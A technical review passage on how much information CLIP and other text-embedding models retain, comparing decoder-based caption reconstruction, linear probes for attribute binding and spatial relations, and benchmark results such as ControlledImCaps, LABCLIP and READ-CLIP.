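The repeat also showed how much recovery depends on the training texts. Morris and colleagues had trained two decoders for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, one on texts of up to 32 tokens and another on texts of up to 128, and released only the second. The first had recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly. When Seputis and colleagues used the second on 32-token texts, it recovered 4.8%. It recovered 8.1% of texts of about 81 tokens, even though longer texts seem harder. A similar effect of the training texts may explain why Kamath and colleagues' decoders reproduce "an orange cat" more often than "a cat".

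Rounding the embeddings had a similar effect. On one dataset, storing each number in 8 bits cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0, while search quality stayed the same, evidently because the rounded vectors were close enough to the originals for matching. The decoder was trained on unrounded vectors, so training one on rounded vectors might recover some of the loss.

Passwords are a good test of the language prior, because knowing English helps little with a string like "jdysfguda18". The 128-token decoder still recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. At least in this test, the embedding must have supplied most of the information.

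Other replications are less conclusive. Seputis and colleagues note that an earlier replication by Zhuang and colleagues used a single dataset. Their own replication matched the published results on some new kinds of text but scored well below them on others, such as scientific abstracts, possibly because the original experiments used different versions of the decoder. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* trained new decoders and reported much lower exact-match scores, between 6.0% and 14.8% for GTR-base. It allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, and its texts of 60 to 80 characters were far shorter than the 128-token limit in training.

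That study also used a language model to paraphrase the general instructions in its test set. Exact match fell for all three encoders, for example from 24.5% to 19.8% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Less common wording might be harder for the encoder to preserve or for the decoder to guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* acknowledges that its results can't separate these explanations, because it ran no test with shuffled or missing embeddings.

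### Searching without a trained decoder

The search over CLIP embeddings in *Robustness in Both Domains* uses no trained decoder. It therefore has no training captions or language prior to bias it toward captions in which dogs, rather than cats, do the chasing. It still recovered only 34% to 44% of the words from the standard encoders, often in the wrong order, with BLEU scores of 6 to 9. A decoder's prior therefore can't be the only reason that reconstructions from CLIP are scrambled.

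This does not show that the encoder lost the word order, because the search stopped well short of its target, at cosines between 0.86 and 0.94. Suppose swapping two nouns lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.97. At CLIP's highest sharpness setting, a difference of 0.03 multiplies the odds by about 20, so it could easily decide a match if it carried over to the comparison with an image. But a search stuck at 0.90 with half the words missing never gets close enough to the target for noun order to separate the best candidates.

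The fine-tuned encoders in the same study support this reading. *Robustness in Both Domains* trained them to give a caption with one altered character nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the intact caption. This training did not reward encoding any word order beyond what CLIP's vectors already contained. Yet the search got closer to its target, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.96, and BLEU rose for every model. The most likely reason is that the new encoders respond more smoothly to small changes in the text, which makes them easier to search. The standard encoders therefore probably captured some of the word order that seemed to be missing.

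A perfect search would overstate how strongly the embedding encodes word order. It would recover the original caption however little word order affected the embedding, as would looking the vector up in a list of all captions. A more useful measure is how much better the original caption matches the embedding than the same words in another order. Computing it takes two passes through the text encoder and no decoder.

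## Linear recoverability

Linear recoverability is the degree to which a given property can be extracted from an embedding with a linear function. CLIP only takes a dot product, so it may be unable to use a detail that T5 can reconstruct from a caption embedding. Kamath and colleagues raise this problem at the end of their paper and suggest that the dot product may need information to be linearly recoverable.

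### What a dot product can read

Let v be an image's vector and t a caption's vector, both of length 1 and with d numbers. CLIP's score is

$$
s(v,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i\,t_i
$$

For a fixed image, the vᵢ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the caption's vector. CLIP scores caption 1 higher than caption 2 when v · (t₁ − t₂) is positive. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the same relation with the roles reversed. When CLIP sorts pictures into categories, each category's text vector acts as a linear classifier of image vectors.

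A linear probe does the same kind of calculation, but training chooses its weights to suit one property. If the property has K possible values, such as eight colours, the probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b for each value and predicts

$$
\hat y=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\left(w_k\cdot t+b_k\right)
$$

Researchers usually measure linear recoverability by the probe's accuracy on held-out captions. The probe can ignore everything in the embedding except the property in question, but CLIP compares the embedding with an image vector that has to represent the whole picture. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't guarantee that CLIP will match captions to images correctly.

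A linear probe's failure doesn't strictly rule out matching either. If every picture had only one possible caption, the image encoder could in principle copy that caption's vector. A unit vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other unit vector, so the right caption would always score highest, however the text encoder stored its content. But real pictures fit many captions, which differ in phrasing and in how much of the scene they mention. All of these captions must score higher than the wrong ones against the same image vector, which is much easier if the relevant property is encoded linearly.

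### An embedding that T5 could read and CLIP could not

Suppose a text encoder stores only two facts about each caption in which a cat chases a dog or a dog chases a cat. The number a is +1 if the caption mentions the cat first and −1 if it mentions the dog first. The number b is +1 if the verb is active ("chasing") and −1 if it is passive ("chased by"). The embedding is (a, b)/√2, which has length 1. The cat is the chaser whenever the product ab is +1.

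| Caption | a | b | ab | Chaser | Score with image vector (p, q), times √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat chasing a dog | +1 | +1 | +1 | cat | p + q |
| a dog chased by a cat | −1 | −1 | +1 | cat | −p − q |
| a dog chasing a cat | −1 | +1 | −1 | dog | −p + q |
| a cat chased by a dog | +1 | −1 | −1 | dog | p − q |

A nonlinear reader can multiply the two signs and always identify the chaser. T5 could also reproduce all four captions exactly, so this encoder would score 100% on exact match.

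For a photograph of a cat chasing a dog, the scores of the two correct captions add up to zero, and so do those of the two wrong ones, so no image vector can rank both correct captions above both wrong ones. Each correct caption can be compared with each wrong one, which gives four comparisons. "A cat chasing a dog" scores higher than "a dog chasing a cat" only if p is positive, while "a dog chased by a cat" scores higher than "a cat chased by a dog" only if p is negative. The other two comparisons require opposite signs of q. Apart from ties, every image vector therefore gets exactly two of the four comparisons right, which is chance level.

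Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would also give each animal a 50% chance of being the chaser. (A linear classifier with a well-placed threshold can get three of the four captions right. CLIP cannot benefit from this, because a threshold adds the same amount to every caption and cancels when the model compares two of them.)

The encoder could solve the problem by storing the product as a third number, which adds no information because it can be computed from a and b. The embedding becomes (a, b, ab)/√3, and the image vector (0, 0, 1) then gives both correct captions a score of 0.58 and both wrong ones −0.58.

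In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that no space with cosine scoring can represent the basic content of images together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. They first derive the best vector for an image of two objects, which is the sum of the two objects' vectors. But their condition for representing content requires only that objects in the image score higher than absent ones. Many other vectors can meet this condition, and they can differ in ways that record binding.

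An experiment also counts against the proof. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained pairs of encoders from scratch to match scenes with objects by cosine similarity. Each object was a combination of values, such as a colour and a shape. With 125,000 possible objects, encoders that had seen 40% of them recognised the rest almost perfectly. This shows that cosine scoring allows binding, though it is little evidence about photographs, because both encoders received lists of symbols. A formula that multiplies features of the values together, much like the added term ab, best described the successful encoders' vectors.

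### What this means for Sentence-BERT

T5 can reconstruct more captions from Sentence-BERT's embeddings than from CLIP's. Kamath and colleagues warn that this does not mean CLIP would match images better with Sentence-BERT as its text encoder, because Sentence-BERT's training does not require linear recoverability and CLIP's might.

The difference in training may be smaller than they suggest, because Sentence-BERT's vectors are also meant to be compared by cosine. In the two-number example, "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chased by a cat" have opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1. Training a model to place paraphrases close together would strongly discourage this arrangement. Sentence-BERT could therefore encode much of its extra information linearly, but exact match is not enough to establish this.

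Some newer text-only encoders do store roles linearly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on 23,717 sentences to identify the subject and object from 77 options each and the verb from five. The probes were almost perfect for EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For ModernBERT, the subject and verb probes were almost perfect too, but the object probe was less accurate. Training the same probes on Sentence-BERT and CLIP would compare the two encoders more fairly than T5's reconstructions do. Even if the probes were more accurate on Sentence-BERT, someone would still have to train an image encoder to produce vectors that match its embeddings.

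### Colours in two-object captions

Linear probes work extremely well on CLIP for colours. Koishigarina and colleagues tested them on short captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere", written for three sets of computer-generated images. CLEVR has three shapes in eight colours. PUG:SPARE has 12 kinds of animal in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has 32 kinds of animal in red, blue, a grass texture or a stone texture.

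Each object has its own probe, trained on embeddings from a frozen text encoder. The cube probe, for example, receives the embedding of a caption that mentions a cube and predicts the cube's colour. It should predict red for "red cube and blue sphere" and blue for "blue cube and red sphere". The two captions contain the same words, so knowing which words appear isn't enough to predict the colour.

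The probes were right for 99% to 100% of test captions with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 98% to 99% with ViT-B/32. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for PUG:SPAR and 12.5% for the other two datasets. Accuracy stayed above 80% with more shapes in the CLEVR captions, up to ten.

Koishigarina and colleagues held out combinations of two objects, but not individual pairs of colour and object, so the test captions were new only as combinations. If "brown cube and red cylinder" was in the test set, "brown cube and blue sphere" could still be in the training set. The probe therefore had to recognise a brown cube it had been trained on, next to a different object. The design can't test unfamiliar pairs of colour and object, because a cube probe trained without any brown cubes can't learn the answer "brown".

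The CLEVR test is also small. Of the 192 combinations, 128 include a cube, and a tenth of those, about 13, are used for testing. PUG:SPARE has 616 combinations for each animal, with about 62 used for testing, so its result is stronger evidence. The researchers point out that PUG:SPAR allows a shortcut because the animal on the left is always blue or grass and the one on the right is always red or stone. They created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

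### How much a bag-of-words encoder retains

The researchers also tried to build an encoder without binding. They gave CLIP's text encoder new random weights and trained it to predict which colours a CLEVR caption contained, but not which object had which colour. The usual linear probes, trained on its embeddings, reached 85% accuracy. CLIP's own embeddings did better, so Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding.

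But 85% is far too high for a real bag of words. The two objects in a CLEVR caption have the same colour one time in eight, and then a list of colours is enough. In the other seven cases the probe would have to guess which of two colours belongs to the cube. The best possible accuracy is about

$$
\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 56\%
$$

The encoder therefore kept most of the binding information in linear form, although its training never rewarded it for doing so.

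Even an untrained encoder keeps some binding information. Uselis and colleagues embedded captions built from 400 possible objects and counted a caption as correct only if the probe ranked both of its objects above all the others. The probe was right for 100% of captions with CLIP and for 60% with the same network at random weights. A transformer that mixes words and positions into several hundred numbers evidently makes much of the binding linearly readable without training. For judging how much CLIP's training adds, 60% and 85% are better baselines than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

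### Sums of objects

The follow-up study also explains how the probes succeed. Uselis and colleagues found that the embedding of a two-object caption is close to the sum of one vector for each object. Such sums account for 90% of the variance in CLIP ViT-B/32's caption embeddings, or 92% if each object has a different vector for each position in the caption.

If the vector for a red cube were just the vector for "red" plus the vector for "cube", the sum would lose the binding, because "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" would have the same total. Each object's vector must therefore contain something extra:

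$$
u_{\text{red cube}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}}
$$

Swapping the colours leaves the sum of the colour and shape terms unchanged, so the two captions' embeddings differ only in their r terms. These terms are fairly small. Colours and shapes alone explain 83% to 84% of the variance, and whole objects add only 7 or 8 percentage points. But a linear probe can give heavy weight to a small signal. When the researchers subtracted the colour and shape vectors from the embeddings, new probes still identified the objects in 99% of captions. Subtracting the whole object vectors reduced this to 4%.

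The r terms don't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of colours and shapes, then tested them on objects missing from the training data. The predicted embeddings usually had the right colours and shapes but often the wrong pairings. CLIP may thus have something close to a separate entry for each familiar coloured object. A probe trained on red cubes can find their entry, but this training wouldn't help it with an unfamiliar object.

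### Changing one word

Garg and Shani's one-word edits are a stricter test of linear readability, because a probe that relied on the nouns would not detect a change from "behind" to "in front of".

Their score, called EICS (Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability), is the share of changed captions for which a probe trained only on unchanged ones predicts the new label, minus the share expected from guessing:

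$$
\text{EICS}=\Pr\left[f(h(\tilde x))=\tilde y\right]-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}
$$

Here x̃ is the changed caption, ỹ is its new label, h is the text encoder's state at the end-of-text marker, f is the probe and |𝒞| is the number of possible labels. The highest possible score is 0.917 with 12 colours and 0.938 with 16 spatial relations.

The table compares the scores for ViT-B/32 with those of a probe that received only word counts. The last column for each property is CLIP's score as a share of this baseline:

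| Captions | Colour: CLIP | Colour: word counts | Colour: share kept | Relation: CLIP | Relation: word counts | Relation: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five template sentences | 0.312 | 0.332 | 94% | 0.070 | 0.372 | 19% |
| One template sentence | 0.765 | 0.784 | 98% | 0.487 | 0.938 | 52% |
| Short descriptions written by people | 0.890 | 0.917 | 97% | 0.291 | 0.938 | 31% |

The scores in the first row are low even for word counts because the task is partly impossible. A five-sentence caption usually mentions several relations, and the label is the one the researchers chose to change. A one-sentence caption mentions only one relation, but CLIP still keeps only about half of the signal.

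The score was 0.930 at the relation word's own tokens and 0.070 at the end-of-text marker, but this mainly means that the state at a word's position still identifies that word. Averaging the states of all the tokens raised the score from 0.487 to 0.702 for single sentences but barely raised it for five.

Crowding probably explains part of the loss in long captions. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, measured how far a caption's embedding moves when one object or attribute changes. Adding items of the same type shrank this distance more than adding items of another type, after they controlled for the number of words. They did not test relations this way, but a caption with five relations may well have the same problem.

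Near-synonyms explain another part. When Garg and Shani merged labels such as "above" with "over" and "on" with "on top of", CLIP's score on the long captions rose from 0.066 to 0.227, or 60% of the baseline, on one of their five data splits. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be confusions between relations that describe almost the same scene.

### Is the relation lost or only faint?

A relation could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect, like the chaser in the two-number example. Garg and Shani tested this with a small neural network, which raised the score on long captions from 0.066 to just 0.086. A simple nonlinear code is therefore unlikely, although a network trained on about 1,200 captions might miss a complicated one.

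The training settings are another possible cause. Changing a relation in a long caption barely moves the end-of-text state: the old and new states have an average cosine of 0.992, compared with 0.943 for a colour. On vectors of length 1, this is a distance of

$$
\sqrt{2-2(0.992)}\approx 0.13
$$

for a relation and about 0.34 for a colour. A linear probe needs large weights to separate vectors that lie so close together, and the probes in this study paid a penalty for large weights. Word-count vectors differ much more from each other, so the penalty would affect them less. The neural network had a weaker penalty and still did badly, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the test with rescaled vectors and several penalty strengths would be cheap, and would show whether the relation is missing or just faint.

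The states in this study also come from just before CLIP's final normalisation and matrix multiplication, so they are not quite the vectors that CLIP compares with images. As with the recovery probe, this probably makes little difference.

### Why exact match can be so low

A linear probe can read the colour of a cube almost perfectly, yet T5 reconstructs only about a quarter of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog" from ViT-L/14. Much of this gap comes from differences between the tests:

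| | Kamath and colleagues | Koishigarina and colleagues | Garg and Shani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | T5-large | One linear probe per object | One linear probe for colours, one for relations |
| Possible answers | Any sentence | 4 or 8 attributes | 12 colours or 16 relations |
| Training captions | Web captions | Same template as the test | Same style as the test |
| Test captions | Random, often strange pairs of nouns | New pairs of familiar coloured objects | Captions with one word changed |
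| What the reader must recover | Every word in order | The attribute of a named object | The new colour or relation |

The most obvious difference is the number of possible answers. The cube probe only has to pick one of eight colours, because the caption is already known to mention a cube. T5 has to find two animals and two colours among thousands of words. If it made no binding mistakes and got each of these four words right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right in 24% of captions (0.7⁴), which is about its actual score.

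The training captions also matter. The linear probes were trained on captions with the same wording and objects as the test captions, whereas T5 was trained on web captions, few of which describe two animals of different colours. If CLIP stores each coloured object more or less separately, as the work of Uselis and colleagues suggests, T5 would have had to learn each combination, such as an orange cat or a brown dog, individually. A fixed template also makes decoding easier for the probe because the words always appear in the same places.

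In everyday descriptions, nouns make the relation between objects easier to guess, since a cup, for example, is usually on a table. The relation probe of Garg and Shani was right for 58.7% of the unchanged human descriptions but only about 35% of the changed ones, so it evidently relied partly on the nouns. The template captions assign colours to objects more or less at random, so their nouns don't help a probe predict the colours, which makes the near-perfect colour scores more impressive.

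The studies mostly agree when compared on the same property. Linear probes recover colours easily from CLIP's embeddings, and so does T5 with ViT-L/14 when the caption has a single object. Spatial relations are hard for both. T5 also recovers counts and negation badly, but neither linear-probe study covers them. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether CLIP's embedding space already has a direction for negation, which would make negation linearly recoverable.

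### What remains in dispute

The size of the answer set can't explain every difference. When T5 reconstructs all the right words from one of the two OpenAI models, it still puts them in the wrong order about half the time. Only a few arrangements of those words are possible, so T5 has hardly more options than the cube probe. Either T5 misses binding information that a linear probe can find, or that information is available only for familiar pairs of colour and object, and the results so far don't show which.

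It is also unclear whether CLIP's embeddings encode who does what to whom. Garg and Shani found 57.4% accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped, where guessing gives 50%. This is weak evidence either way. A probe that identifies the subject would be a better test. Such probes are nearly perfect on text-only encoders, so the method can work.

A single experiment could address both questions. It would use captions such as "an orange cat chasing a brown dog", with nouns, colours and roles assigned at random. A linear probe would predict the subject, the object and the colour of each, and T5 would be trained to reconstruct the same captions. Some test captions would combine familiar coloured animals in new ways, and others would include pairings of colour and animal that never appeared in training. The second kind of test is possible here because the probe predicts the subject's colour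 whatever the animal, so it can learn "orange" from foxes and apply it to cats.

| Result on the test captions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both readers succeed, even with new coloured animals | CLIP stores binding in a general, linear form, and the 2023 decoders lacked suitable training |
| Both succeed only with familiar coloured animals | CLIP stores binding separately for each pair |
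| T5 succeeds and the linear probe fails | The embedding holds binding in a nonlinear form that a dot product can't easily use |
| Both fail | The information is missing or too faint for either reader |

The experiment would need an encoder with random weights as a control, since some binding can be read even from such encoders. Including Sentence-BERT would show whether its lead over CLIP remains when the reader is linear. Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's image matching with a linear map, which suggests that a dot product can use some of this information once the image and text vectors are better aligned.

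## Whether recoverability predicts matching with images

Kamath and colleagues built the recovery probe to help explain why CLIP often can't tell which caption fits which image. They concluded that recoverability is necessary but not sufficient for matching. On this view, CLIP will do badly at matching on a property, such as a spatial relation, if T5 can't recover it from the caption embedding, and may do badly even if T5 can. Later evidence strongly supports the claim that recoverability isn't sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is at best a rough tendency, with clear exceptions.

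### The argument for necessity

The argument has three premises and a prediction:

1. CLIP's score depends on the caption only through the caption embedding.
2. T5-large, trained on millions of captions, is a much more powerful reader of that embedding than a dot product.
3. If the stronger reader can't recover a property, the weaker one probably can't use it.
4. CLIP should therefore match badly on the properties that T5 recovers badly, such as spatial relations.

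The first premise follows from CLIP's architecture. The second is true in the sense that T5 can compute functions that a dot product can't. The third is the weak point, because T5 and CLIP's image encoder were trained differently and are used for different tasks. The image encoder learned alongside the text encoder on 400 million pairs, so each could adapt to the other. T5 learned to decode text embeddings that were already fixed, using about 2.7 million captions. It also has to write the whole caption, while CLIP only has to give the right caption a higher score than the wrong one.

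Some algebra shows exactly what CLIP needs. Take two images with vectors v₁ and v₂, and their captions with vectors t₁ and t₂. Write Δv for v₁ − v₂ and Δt for t₁ − t₂, and use a bar for the average of two vectors. The text score counts the example as correct if both images select their own captions, which happens when

$$
\tfrac12\,\Delta v\cdot\Delta t > \left|\bar v\cdot\Delta t\right|
$$

The image score counts it as correct if both captions select their own images, which happens when

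$$
\tfrac12\,\Delta v\cdot\Delta t > \left|\bar t\cdot\Delta v\right|
$$

(*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the two names.) The left side, which is the same in both conditions, measures how well the difference between the captions lines up with the difference between the images. The right side is large when both images score higher with the same caption, or both captions score higher with the same image.

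If the two captions had identical embeddings, Δt would be zero and CLIP would fail both tests, so in this strict sense the information has to be in the embedding. But different captions almost always have different embeddings. In practice, passing depends on whether Δt points in a direction that the image vectors share, which T5's success or failure doesn't measure.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a more lenient test that drops the right side. A model passes if the two correct pairs have a higher total score than the two wrong ones, which is equivalent to Δv · Δt being positive. On Winoground, a small version of SigLIP scores 67% on this test, compared with a group score of 10.25%. Chance is also higher on this test, at 50% instead of 16.7%, so the model does moderately better than guessing.

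### ControlledImCaps

To test their prediction, Kamath and colleagues made ControlledImCaps, a set of 600 pairs of COCO photographs with a handwritten caption for each photograph. The two captions in a pair differ by one word, as in "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". Each caption is right for only one photograph, so always choosing the more plausible sentence gives a model no advantage.

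The pairs cover six types of caption, apparently with 100 pairs each. The spatial ones use only "left" and "right", because COCO had too few clear examples of other relations. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-L/14, next to T5's exact match on the most similar captions in CompPrompts:

| Caption type | Example | Exact match (%) | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, one object | a cat on the right | 28.5 | 4 | 15 |
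| Left or right, two objects | a person to the right of a horse | 4.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Temporal | a dog before catching a frisbee | 26.8 | 7 | 30 |
| Verb, one object | a bird sitting | 71.6 | 84 | 89 |
| Verb, two objects | a person feeding an elephant | 37.2 | 46 | 63 |
| Adjective | a blue fire hydrant | 81.8 | 65 | 85 |

Random scores would give 25 in each of the last two columns. CLIP falls well below that on left and right, probably because it often scores the same photograph higher for both captions, as it does on Winoground.

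The types that T5 recovers well are also the ones that CLIP ViT-L/14 matches well, with a correlation of 0.90 between exact match and image score across the six types. The same calculation gives 0.64 for NegCLIP, 0.46 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and −0.37 for RoBERTa-CLIP. Six points are too few for precise correlations, but if recoverability were necessary for matching, four similar models should not show such different patterns. ViT-L/14, the model in the main text of the 2023 paper, happens to fit the claim best.

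### Comparing reconstruction and matching on the same captions

The exact-match column comes from different captions, with randomly paired nouns, so Kamath and colleagues also ran the ViT-L/14 decoder on the ControlledImCaps captions. They judged these reconstructions by hand so that small errors didn't count as failures.

When T5 got at least one of a pair's two captions wrong, CLIP's image score for that pair was zero 96% of the time, and its text score 83% of the time. When T5 got both captions right, the figures were 59% and 47%. Random scoring would give zero 75% of the time. CLIP was therefore worse than random on the pairs where T5 made a mistake and better than random on the others.

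This is the best evidence for necessity, but caption type could explain it. Spatial and temporal captions might be hard for T5 and CLIP for different reasons. For example, CLIP's image encoder might not record left and right. The two failures would then occur together without either causing the other.

The published figures allow a rough check. Over all 600 pairs, the image score was zero for 65%. For 96% and 59% to average out at 65%, T5 must have failed on about 16% of the pairs, and the text scores imply about 13%. That is roughly one pair in seven, or about 90 pairs. Suppose that all of these were spatial or temporal, and that within each type T5's failures had nothing to do with CLIP's. The average scores for each type would then predict the following:

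| Reconstruction by T5 | Image score zero, predicted (%) | Image score zero, observed (%) | Text score zero, predicted (%) | Text score zero, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one caption wrong | 95 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Both captions right | 60 | 59 | 46 | 47 |

Caption type alone would thus reproduce the whole result to within a point, assuming nearly all failures were spatial or temporal. If half of them were captions with verbs or adjectives, type would explain none of the gap. The published results don't break the failures down by type, but anyone with the original outputs could check by comparing recovered and unrecovered captions within each type.

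The Winoground results have the same weakness. The four models averaged an image score of 20.4 and a text score of 47.2 on captions of at most five words, but only 3.4 and 18.5 on captions of more than ten. Kamath and colleagues link this drop to T5's poor performance on complex captions. But longer captions usually describe more complicated pictures, so the image encoder may contribute just as much to the lower scores.

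The same arithmetic strongly supports the other half of the claim. If T5 failed on only about 90 pairs, it recovered both captions in at least about 200 of the 300 spatial and temporal pairs. The two captions in a pair differ only in the deciding word, so a decoder that guessed from its prior would tend to write the same word twice and get one caption wrong. T5 must usually have recovered "left" or "right", "before" or "after", from the embedding. Yet CLIP matched both captions to the right photographs in only 15 of those 300 pairs. For most of the pairs, the failure therefore occurs after the text is encoded.

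### Good matching without good reconstruction

If recoverability were necessary, no model should match well on a type of caption that T5 recovers badly. RoBERTa-CLIP does exactly this on adjectives, and it is not alone:

| Text encoder and caption type | Exact match (%) | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-CLIP, adjective | 17.0 | 80 | 87 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, one-object verb | 15.4 | 71 | 77 |
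| NegCLIP, one-object verb | 20.6 | 84 | 94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, two-object verb | 6.6 | 43 | 59 |
| RoBERTa-CLIP, left or right with one object | 92.3 | 1 | 10 |

In the last row, by contrast, T5 reproduces captions like "a cat on the left" almost perfectly from RoBERTa-CLIP's embeddings, but RoBERTa-CLIP hardly ever matches them to the right images.

A model can match images with captions that T5 can't write, mainly because choosing a caption is easier than writing one. To choose between "a blue fire hydrant" and "a white fire hydrant", CLIP only has to distinguish blue from white, which takes at most 1 bit of information. To write "an orange cat", T5 has to find both the colour and the animal, which would take 10 bits if each came from a list of 32 equally likely words. T5 also tends to add details, which lowers its score even when the embedding has conveyed the colour perfectly.

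The test captions also differ, since the adjectives in CompPrompts describe people and animals, while those in ControlledImCaps describe ordinary objects in photographs. T5 might recover "a blue fire hydrant" from RoBERTa-CLIP far more often than 17% of the time. The result therefore disproves the claim that a low exact-match score on a type of caption implies poor matching on that type, but it does not prove that CLIP can use a colour that T5 would miss in the same caption.

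A fairer test would have T5 and CLIP choose between the same two captions. T5 would score both captions instead of writing its own, as in the test proposed for swapped word orders. If CLIP could distinguish the captions and T5 could not, recoverability would not be necessary for matching even in this weaker sense.

Average scores also show how little recoverability helps in choosing between models:

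| Text encoder | Exact match on CompPrompts (%) | Average image score | Average text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 48.3 |
| NegCLIP | 28.6 | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa-CLIP | 28.9 | 35.0 | 49.3 |

T5 recovers more than twice as many captions from ViT-L/14 as from ViT-B/32, but ViT-L/14's text score is only about one point higher. Three encoders have nearly the same exact-match rate, but one of them, NegCLIP, matches captions with images clearly better than the other two.

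### LABCLIP changes only a linear map

If the embedding already holds the information, it should be possible to improve matching without changing the text encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues did this with LABCLIP, short for Linear Attribute Binding CLIP. They froze both encoders and multiplied each caption embedding by a learned square matrix A before taking the dot product:

$$
s(v,t)=v\cdot(At)
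$$

The matrix A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the embedding unchanged. Training then adjusts A with a contrastive loss, using captions with swapped attributes as additional wrong answers. For ViT-L/14, A has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the full model.

On CLEVR, the task was to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, for combinations of objects that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.95. On PUG:SPARE, the images of coloured animals, it rose from 0.50 to 0.94. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 1.00 on both.

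Unless A is singular, the recovery probe's linear layer can undo it, just as it can undo the shuffling in the T5 autoencoder control. The captions are therefore exactly as recoverable after the change as before it, so no recovery score could have predicted that matching would improve from near chance to nearly perfect.

Kamath and colleagues explain that recoverability isn't sufficient for matching because errors can also come from the image encoder. LABCLIP leaves the image vectors unchanged as well, so in this case both encoders had the information but stored it in directions that didn't correspond. Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed this by comparing linear probes for colour trained separately on image and caption embeddings. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe weights was 0.20 before the linear map and 0.75 after it.

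Swapped captions were unnecessary on CLEVR, where LABCLIP also reached 0.95 with ordinary batches. CLEVR has only three shapes and eight colours, so the other captions in a batch already include many near-misses. COCO captions are much more varied, and there the swapped captions raised the accuracy of LABCLIP on ViT-B/32 from 59% to 82% on ARO's relation cases. The lower figure is slightly below the 63% that the researchers measured for unmodified CLIP. This fits the explanation that contrastive training does little to teach binding because near-misses are rare in its batches.

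The gain on ARO is harder to interpret. Many of ARO's wrong captions are implausible, and because CLIP's image vectors share a component, a linear map can learn to lower the scores of implausible captions whatever the image. CLEVR doesn't have this problem, since a blue cube is as plausible as a red one. SugarCrepe was designed to reduce it, and on its swapped captions LABCLIP raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, close to NegCLIP's 75%.

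LABCLIP's new alignment made it slightly worse than CLIP at recognising single objects. Its CLEVR test also used new combinations of familiar coloured objects, rather than unfamiliar objects. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text encoders both seem to store such objects almost one by one. When they predicted image embeddings for unfamiliar objects from their colours and shapes, a probe identified the objects less than 20% of the time. A linear map might therefore align the text and image representations of objects in its training data without helping with new ones.

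### Negation is present but too weak

Negation is a similar case, though less clear-cut. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP ViT-B/32 to rank COCO photographs for queries such as "no umbrella". A photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rankings for "an umbrella" and "no umbrella" were almost the same (correlation 0.94). Five fine-tuned models, four of them made for negation, scored between 9% and 19%.

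They then split the query's embedding into a part that the embeddings of the plain concepts can account for and a remainder, and multiplied the remainder by a number λ:

$$
t_\lambda = t_{\text{concepts}} + \lambda\,t_{\text{rest}}
$$

With λ = 1 this is the original embedding. As λ grew, accuracy on single negations rose from 12% to about 66%, so the embedding recorded the negation, but the concept affected the score far more. T5 also recovered negation badly from this encoder, correctly reconstructing 18% of captions like "a cat that is not orange" and under 8% of the other one-object negations. A weak negation signal would explain both the low matching accuracy and the poor reconstruction.

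Amplifying the remainder didn't help with "neither A nor B" queries, because the remainder pointed towards images that contained the objects. Using it alone gave only 17%. Here the problem does seem to start in the text encoder, so even two closely related kinds of caption can have bottlenecks in different places.

### READ-CLIP trains the encoder to support reconstruction

Kamath and colleagues suggested adding a reconstruction loss to CLIP's training. Kwon and colleagues tried this with READ-CLIP, which they fine-tuned from CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100,000 COCO examples. A frozen T5 decoder receives the embedding of one caption and has to produce a different caption of the same image. Its errors train the text encoder. The full loss is

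$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{alignment}}
$$

The alignment loss moves paraphrases closer together, and the contrastive loss already includes altered captions as wrong answers. The model averaged 62.2% on five benchmarks of compositional understanding with the contrastive loss alone. Adding reconstruction raised this to 63.9%, adding alignment instead gave 63.8%, and using both gave 64.1%.

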